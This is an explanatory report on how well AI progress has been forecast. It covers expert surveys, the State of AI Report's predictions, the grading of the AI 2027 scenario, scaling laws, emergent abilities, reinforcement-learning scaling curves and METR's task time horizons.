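AI Digest recruited respondents through its newsletter, social media and personal contacts, so they were far from typical. Nearly three-quarters reported professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, far earlier than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys did.

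Their good benchmark forecasts give little support to that date. The respondents who expected such machines after 2030 predicted the benchmarks at least as well as those who expected them sooner, and the small difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose staff helped to run the survey, noted that the results would "naively" suggest the world was on course for 2030.

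People who agree about next year's benchmark scores can still disagree by decades about when AI will reach general ability, because they interpret the scores differently. Someone who expects rapid gains on benchmarks may also think that benchmarks leave out most of what makes a worker useful. Forecasting scores accurately for a year does not settle this disagreement.

### Revenue, risk ratings and public concern

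The same respondents did worse on questions about AI's effects outside the laboratory. They predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Even Cotra, who finished third overall, predicted only about $17 billion.

An outdated starting figure caused part of the error in the revenue forecasts. The survey listed revenue of $4.7 billion, an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. It grew almost fivefold, so even tripling the correct starting figure would have given a forecast far too low, at $19.2 billion. Only 58% of the 80% intervals contained the actual result, the lowest share in the survey.

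By contrast, forecasters overestimated public concern. Gallup, a polling company, regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. The median forecast was that 2% would name computers or advancing technology by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did.

Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counted all three as having happened. The median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to all three questions.

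That grade depends heavily on the weapons question, and OpenAI had replaced its rating system in April 2025. Binksmith and colleagues wrote in May that the change would make the question impossible to resolve. Without the weapons question, the average Brier score improves to 0.14. Either way, the questions partly tested whether people could predict a company's decisions about its own rules.

### AI 2027

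Some forecasters describe how a whole year will unfold, rather than estimating separate quantities as in a survey. In April 2025, AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman during 2027. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's first year with what happened. For each measurable prediction, the group estimated how fast progress had been relative to the scenario. Progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace.

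That average combines very different results:

| Measure | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top US company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65% figure also depends on how the group combined its results. It first averaged the results within each category, such as computing power or revenue, and then averaged across the categories. A simple average of the individual predictions gives 75%, but nearly half of those predictions concerned computing power, which the group considers less informative about AI's abilities.

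The scenario was least accurate about uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up its developers' work. Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, points out that uplift was only 17% of what the scenario predicted, and objects that the overall figure mostly reflects benchmark scores and data-centre construction. This matters because the scenario depends on AI accelerating AI research. If that acceleration is late, building data centres on schedule does little to make the forecast accurate.

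Uplift is also hard to measure. AI Futures Project says it had overestimated uplift at the start of 2025, so the low grade reflects a bad starting figure as well as slow progress during the year. In a controlled trial by METR, experienced programmers took longer on their tasks with AI tools from early 2025 than without them. In a later survey of Anthropic's technical staff, the median estimate was that AI had doubled their coding speed. The survey collected impressions, while the trial measured completion times, so the difference between the results need not mean that AI had improved.

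The scenario's descriptions were more accurate than its numbers. It predicted, roughly correctly, that companies would market agents as personal assistants but few people would use them, and that specialised coding agents would begin to change programming. However, the group graded its own work, and some descriptions were easy to get right. The group admits that one long passage on how companies train models was already true when the scenario appeared.

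Progress then sped up. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), AI coding agents had improved faster than the group expected over the previous three to five months. A grade based only on 2025 therefore soon stopped reflecting the pace of progress.

### Eight years of predictions from the State of AI Report

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has the longest record of one-year predictions described here. Each edition makes about ten and grades those from the year before. Of 69 graded predictions since 2018, State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a 48% success rate, or 57% with half credit for partial hits.

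A rate near half is better than random guessing would achieve, because most of the predictions name a specific and unusual event, such as the collapse of a particular takeover. But the predictions don't include probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration or calculate a Brier score.

Many of the failed predictions were right about direction but wrong about timing. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Asian chip makers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year, but this didn't happen until 2022. In the 2018 to 2024 editions, predictions about company products and adoption scored 75% with half credit, and those about investment and geopolitics scored 38%. The investment and geopolitics categories contain only four predictions each, so the difference may be chance.

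The grading is sometimes generous. In 2023 the report predicted that an AI-generated song would reach the top ten of the main US chart or a Spotify list of the year's top hits. The report marked this prediction correct, citing an earlier song and another that reached number 27 in Germany. Independent judges might well have counted fewer correct predictions overall.

The latest batch of predictions, made in 2025 and graded in 2026, had the lowest strict success rate, with two hits, five partial hits and three misses. Two of the ten concerned long tasks for AI agents. One was that a major retailer would make more than 5% of its online sales through purchases by agents, and that spending on advertising aimed at agents would reach $5 billion. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) found no evidence that either had happened. It gave partial credit to the other prediction, that agents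 would make a meaningful scientific discovery from hypothesis to finished paper. Several groups had reported such discoveries, but scientists did not broadly agree that they were significant.

### Cotra's predictions for 2026

Cotra's forecasts are the best detailed record for 2026, because she gave probabilities for ten specific tasks and ranges for several quantities. One quantity was METR's time horizon, which here means the length of software tasks that a model completes half the time. In January the best model had reached 4 hours 49 minutes. In Planned Obsolescence, she predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

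By March she considered this much too low. METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and in Planned Obsolescence (2026) she raised her forecast to more than 100 hours. She also warned that the measurement was very noisy. METR had few long tasks left that could challenge the best models, and its 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

Later evidence fits her first forecast of 24 hours better than her revised forecast of 100. In November 2026, METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of tasks with checkable answers. The new tasks are harder, so the figure might have been higher on the old ones, and the year is not over. Still, the first forecast looks close, and the revision looks like an overreaction to one striking result. People who forecast FrontierMath just after o3 had made the same kind of error.

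Cotra's ten tasks came in pairs. In each pair, she gave the easier task about an 80% chance of being achieved by the end of 2026 and the harder one about 20%. The table gives her verdicts in August.

| Domain | Task at about 80% | Status | Task at about 20% | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Pokémon, as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Slay the Spire 2, like a top player | Not done |
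| Logistics | Organise a child's party | Unclear | Organise a 100-guest wedding | Far off |
| Video | Coherent four-minute film | Close | Festival-standard film of over ten minutes | Not done |
| Designing games | Simple two-hour story game | Probably done | Excellent ten-hour game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Paper for a top journal | Ambiguous |

Cotra judged that AI progress was well ahead of her predictions in mathematics, somewhat ahead in playing and designing games, and about on track in logistics and video. Across all five domains, she thought milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had expected.

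The evidence behind these verdicts varies a lot. In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours, which anyone can compare with a child's time. For Slay the Spire, a strategy card game, she relied on a project that gave agents game-specific software. The agents won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a slightly higher one. The best video examples she could find were simple scenes, such as fish swimming. Two AI models did much of the searching and helped her grade, and one at first counted the four-minute film as done.

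The estimate of 30 to 50% in Planned Obsolescence probably overstates how far AI exceeded the forecaster's expectations in ordinary work, since her tasks were easy to specify and so easier for AI. Still, AI did exceed her predictions, even though several people whose judgment she respects had told her when she made them that the predictions were too optimistic about AI.

One expert panel's forecast for 2026 also looks too low. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median expert answered 3.4 hours, more than double the starting figure of 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that METR measured 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

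Another forecast was less accurate. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's problems soon after the survey closed. The problems change over time, so later scores could be lower, but most of the gain that the experts had expected over five years had already happened.

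AI Digest repeated its survey for 2026, adding questions on uplift, and closed it on 25 January. Those forecasts resolve at the end of December.

### What a year's foresight has been worth

A useful forecast has to beat the assumption that nothing will change. On the four AI Digest benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecasts for 2025 missed by 10 points on average. Assuming no change would have given an average error of 40 points, or 28 using the latest scores available while the survey was open. Even compared with the 28-point error, the forecasts were roughly two-thirds closer to the actual scores.

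Forecasts in Steinhardt's contest improved much less on an assumption of no change. The forecast for MATH in 2022 missed by 38 points, while assuming no change would have missed by 43. The 2021 forecasters expected progress to stay gradual, but Minerva arrived within the year. In 2025, most respondents answered just after o3's jump and could take it into account, and no further surprise of that size followed on FrontierMath. Year-ahead score forecasts have been accurate when the main new method was already public and inaccurate when it was not.

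For effects in the wider world, the record is mixed even by the modest standard of beating an assumption of no change. The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of about two, but assuming no growth would have been wrong by a factor of more than six. On public concern, the median forecast missed by 1.4 percentage points, while assuming no change would have missed by about 0.2.

Too few forecasts about practical tasks, such as organising an event, have been graded to calculate anything similar. Cotra was right that a wedding would be much harder for AI to organise than a party, but eight months into the year she could not tell whether AI could organise the party. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did worse on real-world effects partly because good data to extrapolate from was scarcer, and it recommends collecting more. More data would help with tasks like organising events, where even AI's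 current ability is uncertain. It may not be enough, since one of the survey's largest errors was on companies' revenue, which was among its better-measured quantities.

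## Can a model's abilities be predicted before it is trained?

Survey respondents and contest entrants worked mostly from published results, but a company about to train a large model can also train a series of small ones, measure how they improve with size, and extend the pattern to the large one. Developers need such forecasts because they can usually train a model of the largest size only once, as *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) points out. The method has worked well for predicting a model's average error on text, but much less well for predicting which tasks the model will be able to do.

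### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. For each token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and researchers average this over many tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 25% would have a loss of 1.39, and raising that probability to 50% would lower the loss to 0.69.

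A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates this loss to a model's size, data or computing power. The simplest version uses computing power alone:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

- L(C) is the loss of a model trained with computing power C, which researchers count in arithmetic operations.
- E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of computing power removes. Many different words could follow "She opened the", so even a perfect model could not be certain of the next one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) equates E with the entropy of natural text, meaning this built-in unpredictability.
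- A is the size of the removable part of the loss when C equals one unit.
- α (alpha) controls how quickly the removable part shrinks as C grows.

To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, let E be 2, A be 1 and α be 0.1, and let the smallest model use one unit of computing power.

| Computing power | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removable loss | 1.000 | 0.794 | 0.631 | 0.501 | 0.398 | 0.251 |
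| Total loss | 3.000 | 2.794 | 2.631 | 2.501 | 2.398 | 2.251 |

Every tenfold increase in computing power removes about 21% of the remaining loss above E, so the gains shrink at a steady rate.

To fit the formula, researchers train several small models with different amounts of computing power and measure the loss of each. If they subtract the right value of E and take logarithms, the points fall on a straight line:

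log(L − E) = log A − α·log C

A computer searches for the values of E, A and α that bring the curve closest to the measurements. The researchers then use the formula to calculate the large model's expected loss from its computing power.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes such a forecast for GPT-4. The company fitted the curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. It predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, without looking at partial results, and reports that the prediction was highly accurate. It measured the loss on its own computer code, which it had kept out of the training data.

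Extending a curve that far requires very precise measurements. Suppose a researcher has only the three smallest models in the table and measures the third loss as 2.641 instead of 2.631. The curve through the three points then predicts a loss of 2.33 for the largest model instead of 2.25, so the error grows eightfold. Real studies reduce this problem by training more models but don't eliminate it.

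Small models also show a pattern only when researchers tune their training settings carefully. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted a law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and tested it on one with 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of training settings at each size, they saw no law. With 64 combinations the law was visible but imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256. They warn that even then, small errors compound when researchers extend the curve.

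### Two laws that disagreed

A developer can spend computing power on a larger model or on more training data. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore used a formula with a separate term for each:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and training compute is roughly 6·N·D. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), which re-examines their work, reports that they trained over 400 models. The fit implied that when a model's size doubles, its training data should double too.

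An equally influential law from 2020, by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, had implied that model size should grow much faster than training data. Developers followed it, and for about two years they built models that were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. Hoffmann's team then trained Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters of an earlier model, Gopher, but performed better with similar computing power.

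Researchers give different reasons for Kaplan's error. *Agentic Large Language Models* attributes it to using results from early in training, before the models had finished improving. Lourie and colleagues cite work that traces the disagreement to choices such as how to count parameters and how to tune small models. On either account, the constants in a scaling law depend partly on how researchers trained their small models.

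Bengio and colleagues report that scaling laws have held while models grew a millionfold in size. They also warn that these laws are observed patterns and may break down beyond the range observed so far.

### From loss to task scores

Even a perfect forecast of loss is not enough to predict whether a model will be able to repair a program or solve an equation, because loss is an average over every kind of text, and only a small share of tokens may depend on the ability in question. Loss is even less useful for predicting commercial value. Bengio and colleagues note that OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its technical improvements were consistent with scaling laws.

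Researchers often bridge the gap with two fitted curves. The scaling law converts computing power into loss, and another curve converts loss into a score on a particular task. To fit the task curve, they test their small models on the task and compare each score with the model's loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, give a common form:

score = a·exp(c·L) + b

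The constants a, b and c differ from task to task. A forecaster puts the planned computing power into the scaling law, gets a loss, and puts that loss into the task curve.

An error in the predicted loss carries over to the predicted task score. If the score rises by 6 percentage points whenever the loss falls by 0.1, the loss error of 0.08 in the invented example becomes a score error of about 5 points. Any error in the task curve adds to that.

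The method depends on models with the same loss having the same abilities. Several studies have found that this is roughly true, even when the models differ in size. Lourie and colleagues (2026) rely on evidence that it also holds across different model designs, provided the training data stay the same. That condition seriously limits the method, because a developer may change the data between models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes a case of two models that had the same loss but very different abilities after a shift in the kind of text.

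Performance on a task often changes irregularly as a model's loss falls. Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or had no trend.

Small changes in method also affected the results. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies and found that the trends differed between the studies for three of them. Scores on a test of common sense rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in the other, which used a different number of answer choices. In another comparison, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which of two training datasets looked better.

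The 39% figure is not an estimate for today's largest models. One of the two studies used models with at most a billion parameters, and some trends may have been invisible only because the range of losses was too narrow. But the result shows that a forecaster has to confirm that each task has a smooth trend before extending it.

### Emergent abilities

A task curve can't be used to predict larger models' scores while every small model scores no better than chance, because there is no trend to extend. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected many cases in which larger models succeeded at such tasks. They called these abilities emergent and concluded that nobody could have predicted them by extending the small models' results.

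Arithmetic is their best-known example. On a test of short sums, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did until they reached 68 billion. Berti and colleagues cite similar figures for three-digit addition, with accuracy of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

A flat score can also mislead people about the cause of failure. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected the model's basic design and suggested a different one. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change, using 540 billion parameters. Forecasters who in 2021 took a 7% score on competition mathematics as a sign of slow progress made a related mistake.

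### All-or-nothing scoring

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come mainly from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is L tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, then:

accuracy ≈ p^L

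A smooth rise in p can therefore produce a sudden rise in accuracy. The same formula applies to the 50-step project described earlier, because one uncorrected mistake ruins it.

| Accuracy per step | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of steps done correctly | 45 | 47.5 | 49.5 |
| Chance of completing all 50 | 0.5% | 8% | 61% |

The average number of correct steps rises by only a tenth, but the chance of success goes from almost zero to more than 50%. A small test can make the change look even sharper. A model with 90% accuracy per step has about a 60% chance of failing 100 projects in a row, which a tester would record as a score of zero.

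Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, the models improved smoothly with size. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but added many more test questions, even the small models did better than chance.

They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tests that had supplied many of the claimed examples. Over 92% of the emergent abilities there appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match with the right answer, and the other gave credit only if the model ranked the right option highest. On tasks where LaMDA's performance had seemed to jump, the jump disappeared when they used the Brier score, which gives credit for putting more probability on the right option.

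This explains how a steady trend can produce a threshold crossing, but a forecaster still has to estimate what the accuracy per step will be and when a model will reach it. Small errors in the estimated accuracy greatly change the forecast. At 96% per step, the chance of completing 50 steps is 13%, at 97% it is 22%, and at 98% it is 36%.

The formula also leaves out recovery from mistakes. Suppose a model gets 90% of steps right and then fixes nine out of ten of its errors. It will perform like a model with 99% accuracy, and its chance of finishing the task will rise from 0.5% to 61%. A forecaster who tracked only the first attempt at each step would miss that change. In open-ended work, even the number of steps may be unknown in advance, and there is no answer key for checking each step.

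### Jumps that remain under partial credit

Wei and colleagues had already called the scoring explanation incomplete. Many of their examples were multiple-choice questions with a single answer, so long chains of tokens could not explain the jumps in those scores. They also pointed out that strict scoring of the final answer doesn't explain why a model's intermediate steps improve. They found that loss on six BIG-Bench tasks fell steadily even while scores stayed near chance, but this did not let them predict the model size at which scores would rise.

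Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked for jumps under smoother scoring. They saved copies of their models at intervals during training and tested them on two large sets of exam questions, one in English and one in Chinese. They measured the probability each model gave to the right option and its Brier score. Both measures began to improve only once the model's loss had fallen below a certain level. If that level were known in advance, a scaling law could help predict when the jump would come, but the researchers found it by testing models that had already passed it.

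Partial credit can also mislead. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487, which equals 9724. An answer of 2724 has only one wrong digit, so it gets nearly full marks on a token-based score, though it is off by 7,000. A model may therefore improve smoothly on such a measure without getting better at arithmetic. They also list tasks, including French-to-English translation, on which scores jumped even with partial credit.

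Chance in training may account for some of the disagreement. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained small models that differed only in the random numbers used to start and order their training, with 200 to 250 models at each size, according to Berti and colleagues. On tasks such as adding long numbers, the runs near the critical size split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. The share that succeeded rose smoothly with size, even though a single run could look like a sudden jump. The two groups remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error.

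If large models behave the same way, a company that trains only one has a single draw from such a distribution, and the best possible forecast would be a probability that the ability appears. Whether large models do behave this way is uncertain, because the evidence comes from artificial tasks and from partly retrained language models of at most 1.5 billion parameters.

Berti and colleagues describe a much larger analysis, covering results from more than 5,700 public models, in which none of 12 benchmarks showed the sharp transition that Wei and colleagues had described. However, models from different developers may reach a threshold at different sizes, so combining their results could make many sharp jumps look like one gradual curve.

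The scoring explanation therefore accounts for many of the original examples but probably not all of them. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable these leaps are and don't yet know whether new methods will make them easier to forecast. In one of their examples, which has little to do with scale, models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. A curve based on tests without that prompt would have missed the improvement, however well it fitted the loss.

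### Tests of task forecasts

OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's programming ability as well as its loss. It used HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and models with no more than a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. Instead of the pass rate itself, it fitted the average logarithm of the pass rate, which changes more steadily when success is rare:

−average of log(pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

OpenAI registered its predictions of GPT-4's performance before training finished. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. It says its predictions were very accurate for one group and almost as accurate for the others, except the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

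This is good evidence that developers can forecast improvement on problems that small models sometimes solve. The method requires every model to solve a problem at least occasionally, so it can't cover problems that all the small models fail, which are the ones where a new ability would show. The report gives no numerical error for the forecasts, and OpenAI acknowledges that some capabilities remain hard to predict. For example, GPT-4 reversed the trend on one test where earlier models had done worse as they got larger.

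Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, measured prediction errors directly. In a family of eight public models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, they used the models trained with less compute to predict how well the one trained with the most would solve school mathematics problems. This was a backtest, so the researchers already had that model's result but left it out of the fit.

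The forecasts were reliable only if the largest model in the fit had used at least about a hundredth of the target model's computing power. The error then levelled off at around 10% of the logarithm of the pass rate. With an error of that size, the forecast would be 3.7% or 6.7% for a true pass rate of 5%, and 47% or 54% for a true rate of 50%. When the researchers allowed 10,000 attempts at each problem, they needed models with at least about a thirtieth of the target's computing power, and the errors were larger.

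The same team also tried forecasting from the probability that a model gives to a correct worked solution, instead of from computing power. A model can give such a solution a higher probability long before it can produce one, so this measure gives some information even when the pass rate is close to zero. The fitted constants stayed stable when the team used models trained with up to 100,000 times less computing power than the target, but the forecasts were only about as accurate as before. The technique also needs a correct solution, which open-ended tasks may not have.

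In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used published results from about 100 public models instead of training a new series. They reduced each model's scores on many benchmarks to a few underlying measures of ability, much as a capability index does, and related those measures to harder tasks. Several abilities that had seemed emergent then followed smooth S-shaped curves. This method gives forecasters far more data than one company's small models, but it assumes that the next model will combine abilities in much the same way as existing ones.

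Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that fine-tuning, or further training on examples of one task, makes jumps in ability happen in weaker models. They fine-tuned small models with different amounts of data, tracked how far the jump moved, and estimated where it would occur without fine-tuning. On four benchmarks, they could in some cases predict whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. This is a much shorter extrapolation than the 10,000-fold extension of GPT-4's loss curve.

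None of these methods has become a dependable general tool. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews attempts to predict task performance from computing power, loss and the probability of the right answer, and concludes that reliable prediction is still a challenge.

### Warning signs during training

A developer who cannot predict an ability before training might still be able to predict it during training. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this on one simple ability, induction, which means continuing a repeated pattern. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text and "A" appears again, a model with this ability predicts "B". Before a model gains this ability, it usually develops an internal component that retrieves information from the previous token. Howe used the appearance of that component as an early warning of induction.

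In 30 training runs that differed only in their random starting numbers, the ability appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. The alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier, or about 15% of the training steps before the ability appeared. A rule based on falling loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. Howe then tested the forecasting rule on new runs without changing it. The ability appeared within the forecast interval in all 10 runs of a wider model and in 9 of 10 runs with a different artificial language.

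To test for false alarms, Howe trained models that could never learn induction, either because their training text contained no repetition or because they had too few layers. The alarm did not sound in any of the first 15. But when Howe designed a language in which looking at the previous token was useful for another reason, the alarm sounded in all 10 runs that could not learn induction.

A stricter rule, which required the internal component and an early change in the model's behaviour to appear together, gave no false alarms in those 10 runs. Across all the tests, none of the properly constructed alarms went off in the 33 runs where the ability could not form. With only 33 runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%.

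The timing rule also had to change, because halving the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the ability. Howe found that a ratio worked better than a fixed number of steps. The ability appeared at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm sounded, so after an alarm at step 5,000, it would be expected near step 5,950. In a further test, all five new runs fell within the rule's range.

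The main experiments used tiny models with two layers, which learned artificial languages and ran on a single consumer graphics card. Howe also found the component appearing before the ability in public language models of up to about a billion parameters, but those had too few comparable runs to test the timing. The larger obstacle is that researchers already knew what comes before induction, whereas nobody has identified a comparable warning sign for most abilities that people want to forecast, such as planning a long project.

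### Scaling curves for reinforcement learning

The scaling laws for loss describe pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Reasoning models then go through reinforcement learning, and developers have quickly increased the amount of this training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the increase from OpenAI's o1 to its successor o3 at more than tenfold.

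Here the quantity to forecast is usually a pass rate, which cannot exceed 100%. Khatri and colleagues therefore fitted an S-shaped curve:

pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

C is the computing power spent on reinforcement learning, and M is the value of C at which the model has made half of its eventual gain. B controls how steeply the curve rises. As C grows, the pass rate approaches the ceiling.

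The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 problems held back from the same collection. They fitted the curve to results up to 50,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour), then continued training to 100,000. The later results closely followed the curve. They had similar success with a larger model, fitting a curve to results up to 16,000 GPU-hours and continuing training to 45,000.

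Predicting the pass rate after compute doubles is a fairly easy test when a model is already close to its ceiling. For example, an invented curve might start at 20%, have a ceiling of 60%, and reach its halfway point at 10,000 GPU-hours, with B equal to 1. The pass rate would be 53% at 50,000 GPU-hours and 56% at 100,000, so a forecaster who assumed no change would miss by only 3 points. The curves are more useful for comparing training methods early on, because Khatri and colleagues found that some methods that lead at small compute budgets fall behind at large ones.

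The ceiling depends on the training recipe. In one experiment, using more precise arithmetic in the final part of the model raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Changing the formula that turns rewards into learning also changed the ceiling, while several other popular adjustments mostly affected how quickly the model reached it. A flattening curve is therefore good evidence that more of the same training will help little, but weak evidence that the ability will soon stop improving.

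It is also unclear how far a curve for one subject applies to another. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to the early part of training and checked them against later results. The reliability of the forecasts varied with the mix of training problems and the subject tested.

Cheng and colleagues also trained two models, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. On a puzzle called BoxNet, Qwen's success rate on a single attempt rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, while Gemma's fell. A developer who knew only the mathematics results could not have predicted either change.

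Even within mathematics, the forecast depends on how many attempts the model gets. Cheng and colleagues often found that reinforcement learning raised the share of problems a model solved in one attempt but lowered the share it solved at least once in 1,024. Their analysis of Qwen's answers suggests that training concentrated the model on familiar strategies, which helps when those strategies work but hurts when a problem needs a rare one. The average number of different strategies it used per question fell from 3.2 to 2.7, although about 13% of its answers after training followed a strategy that had not appeared in the 16 earlier samples for the same question.

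Both teams trained their models on tasks whose answers a program could check, and the curves they fitted track pass rates. These curves cannot be extended to work whose quality takes months to judge, because the pass rate would not be available until long after training ended.

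## What do trend lines predict, and when do they fail?

Outsiders rarely know enough about a company's training runs to use a scaling law, but they can test its models once it releases them. They can then plot the results against release dates, fit a trend line, and extend it into the future without a theory of why models improve.

Scores on a single benchmark make a poor trend line because they cannot go above 100%. As *interpreting the metr time horizons post* points out, nobody can forecast benchmark scores for the AIs of 2035, since tests hard enough to challenge them don't exist yet. Forecasters therefore want a scale with no upper limit. METR measures tasks by how long they take skilled people, and Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. METR's chart is more famous, and The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes researchers and investors studying it for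 signs that AI progress is fading or speeding up.

### From timed engineers to a time horizon

The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) and starts with 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files holds a certain kind of program, take a person seconds. One task of about an hour is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and write a script that does it. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

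To find out how long the tasks take, METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average. They made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the length is two hours. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no usable timings.

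Each model then tries each task about eight times, using software tools, and a program scores the result. Where a task allows partial credit, the researchers set a pass mark at the level of human performance. They then fit a curve for each model:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·(log h − log t)))

- t is the length of the task in human working time.
- h is the model's 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half.
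- β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The fitted curve uses the values of h and β that best match the model's passes and failures. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%, or h divided by 4^(1/β).

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, for example, in November 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR put its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at only 27 minutes. Those two points imply a β of about 0.58 and determine the rest of the curve.

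| Task length | 27 min | 2 h 25 min | 4 h 49 min | 9 h 38 min | 19 h 16 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 80% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 31% |

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A 50% horizon is also an average, and success rates can vary widely between tasks of the same length. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

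The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days. They rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for o3 in 2025.

### The doubling time depends on the starting date

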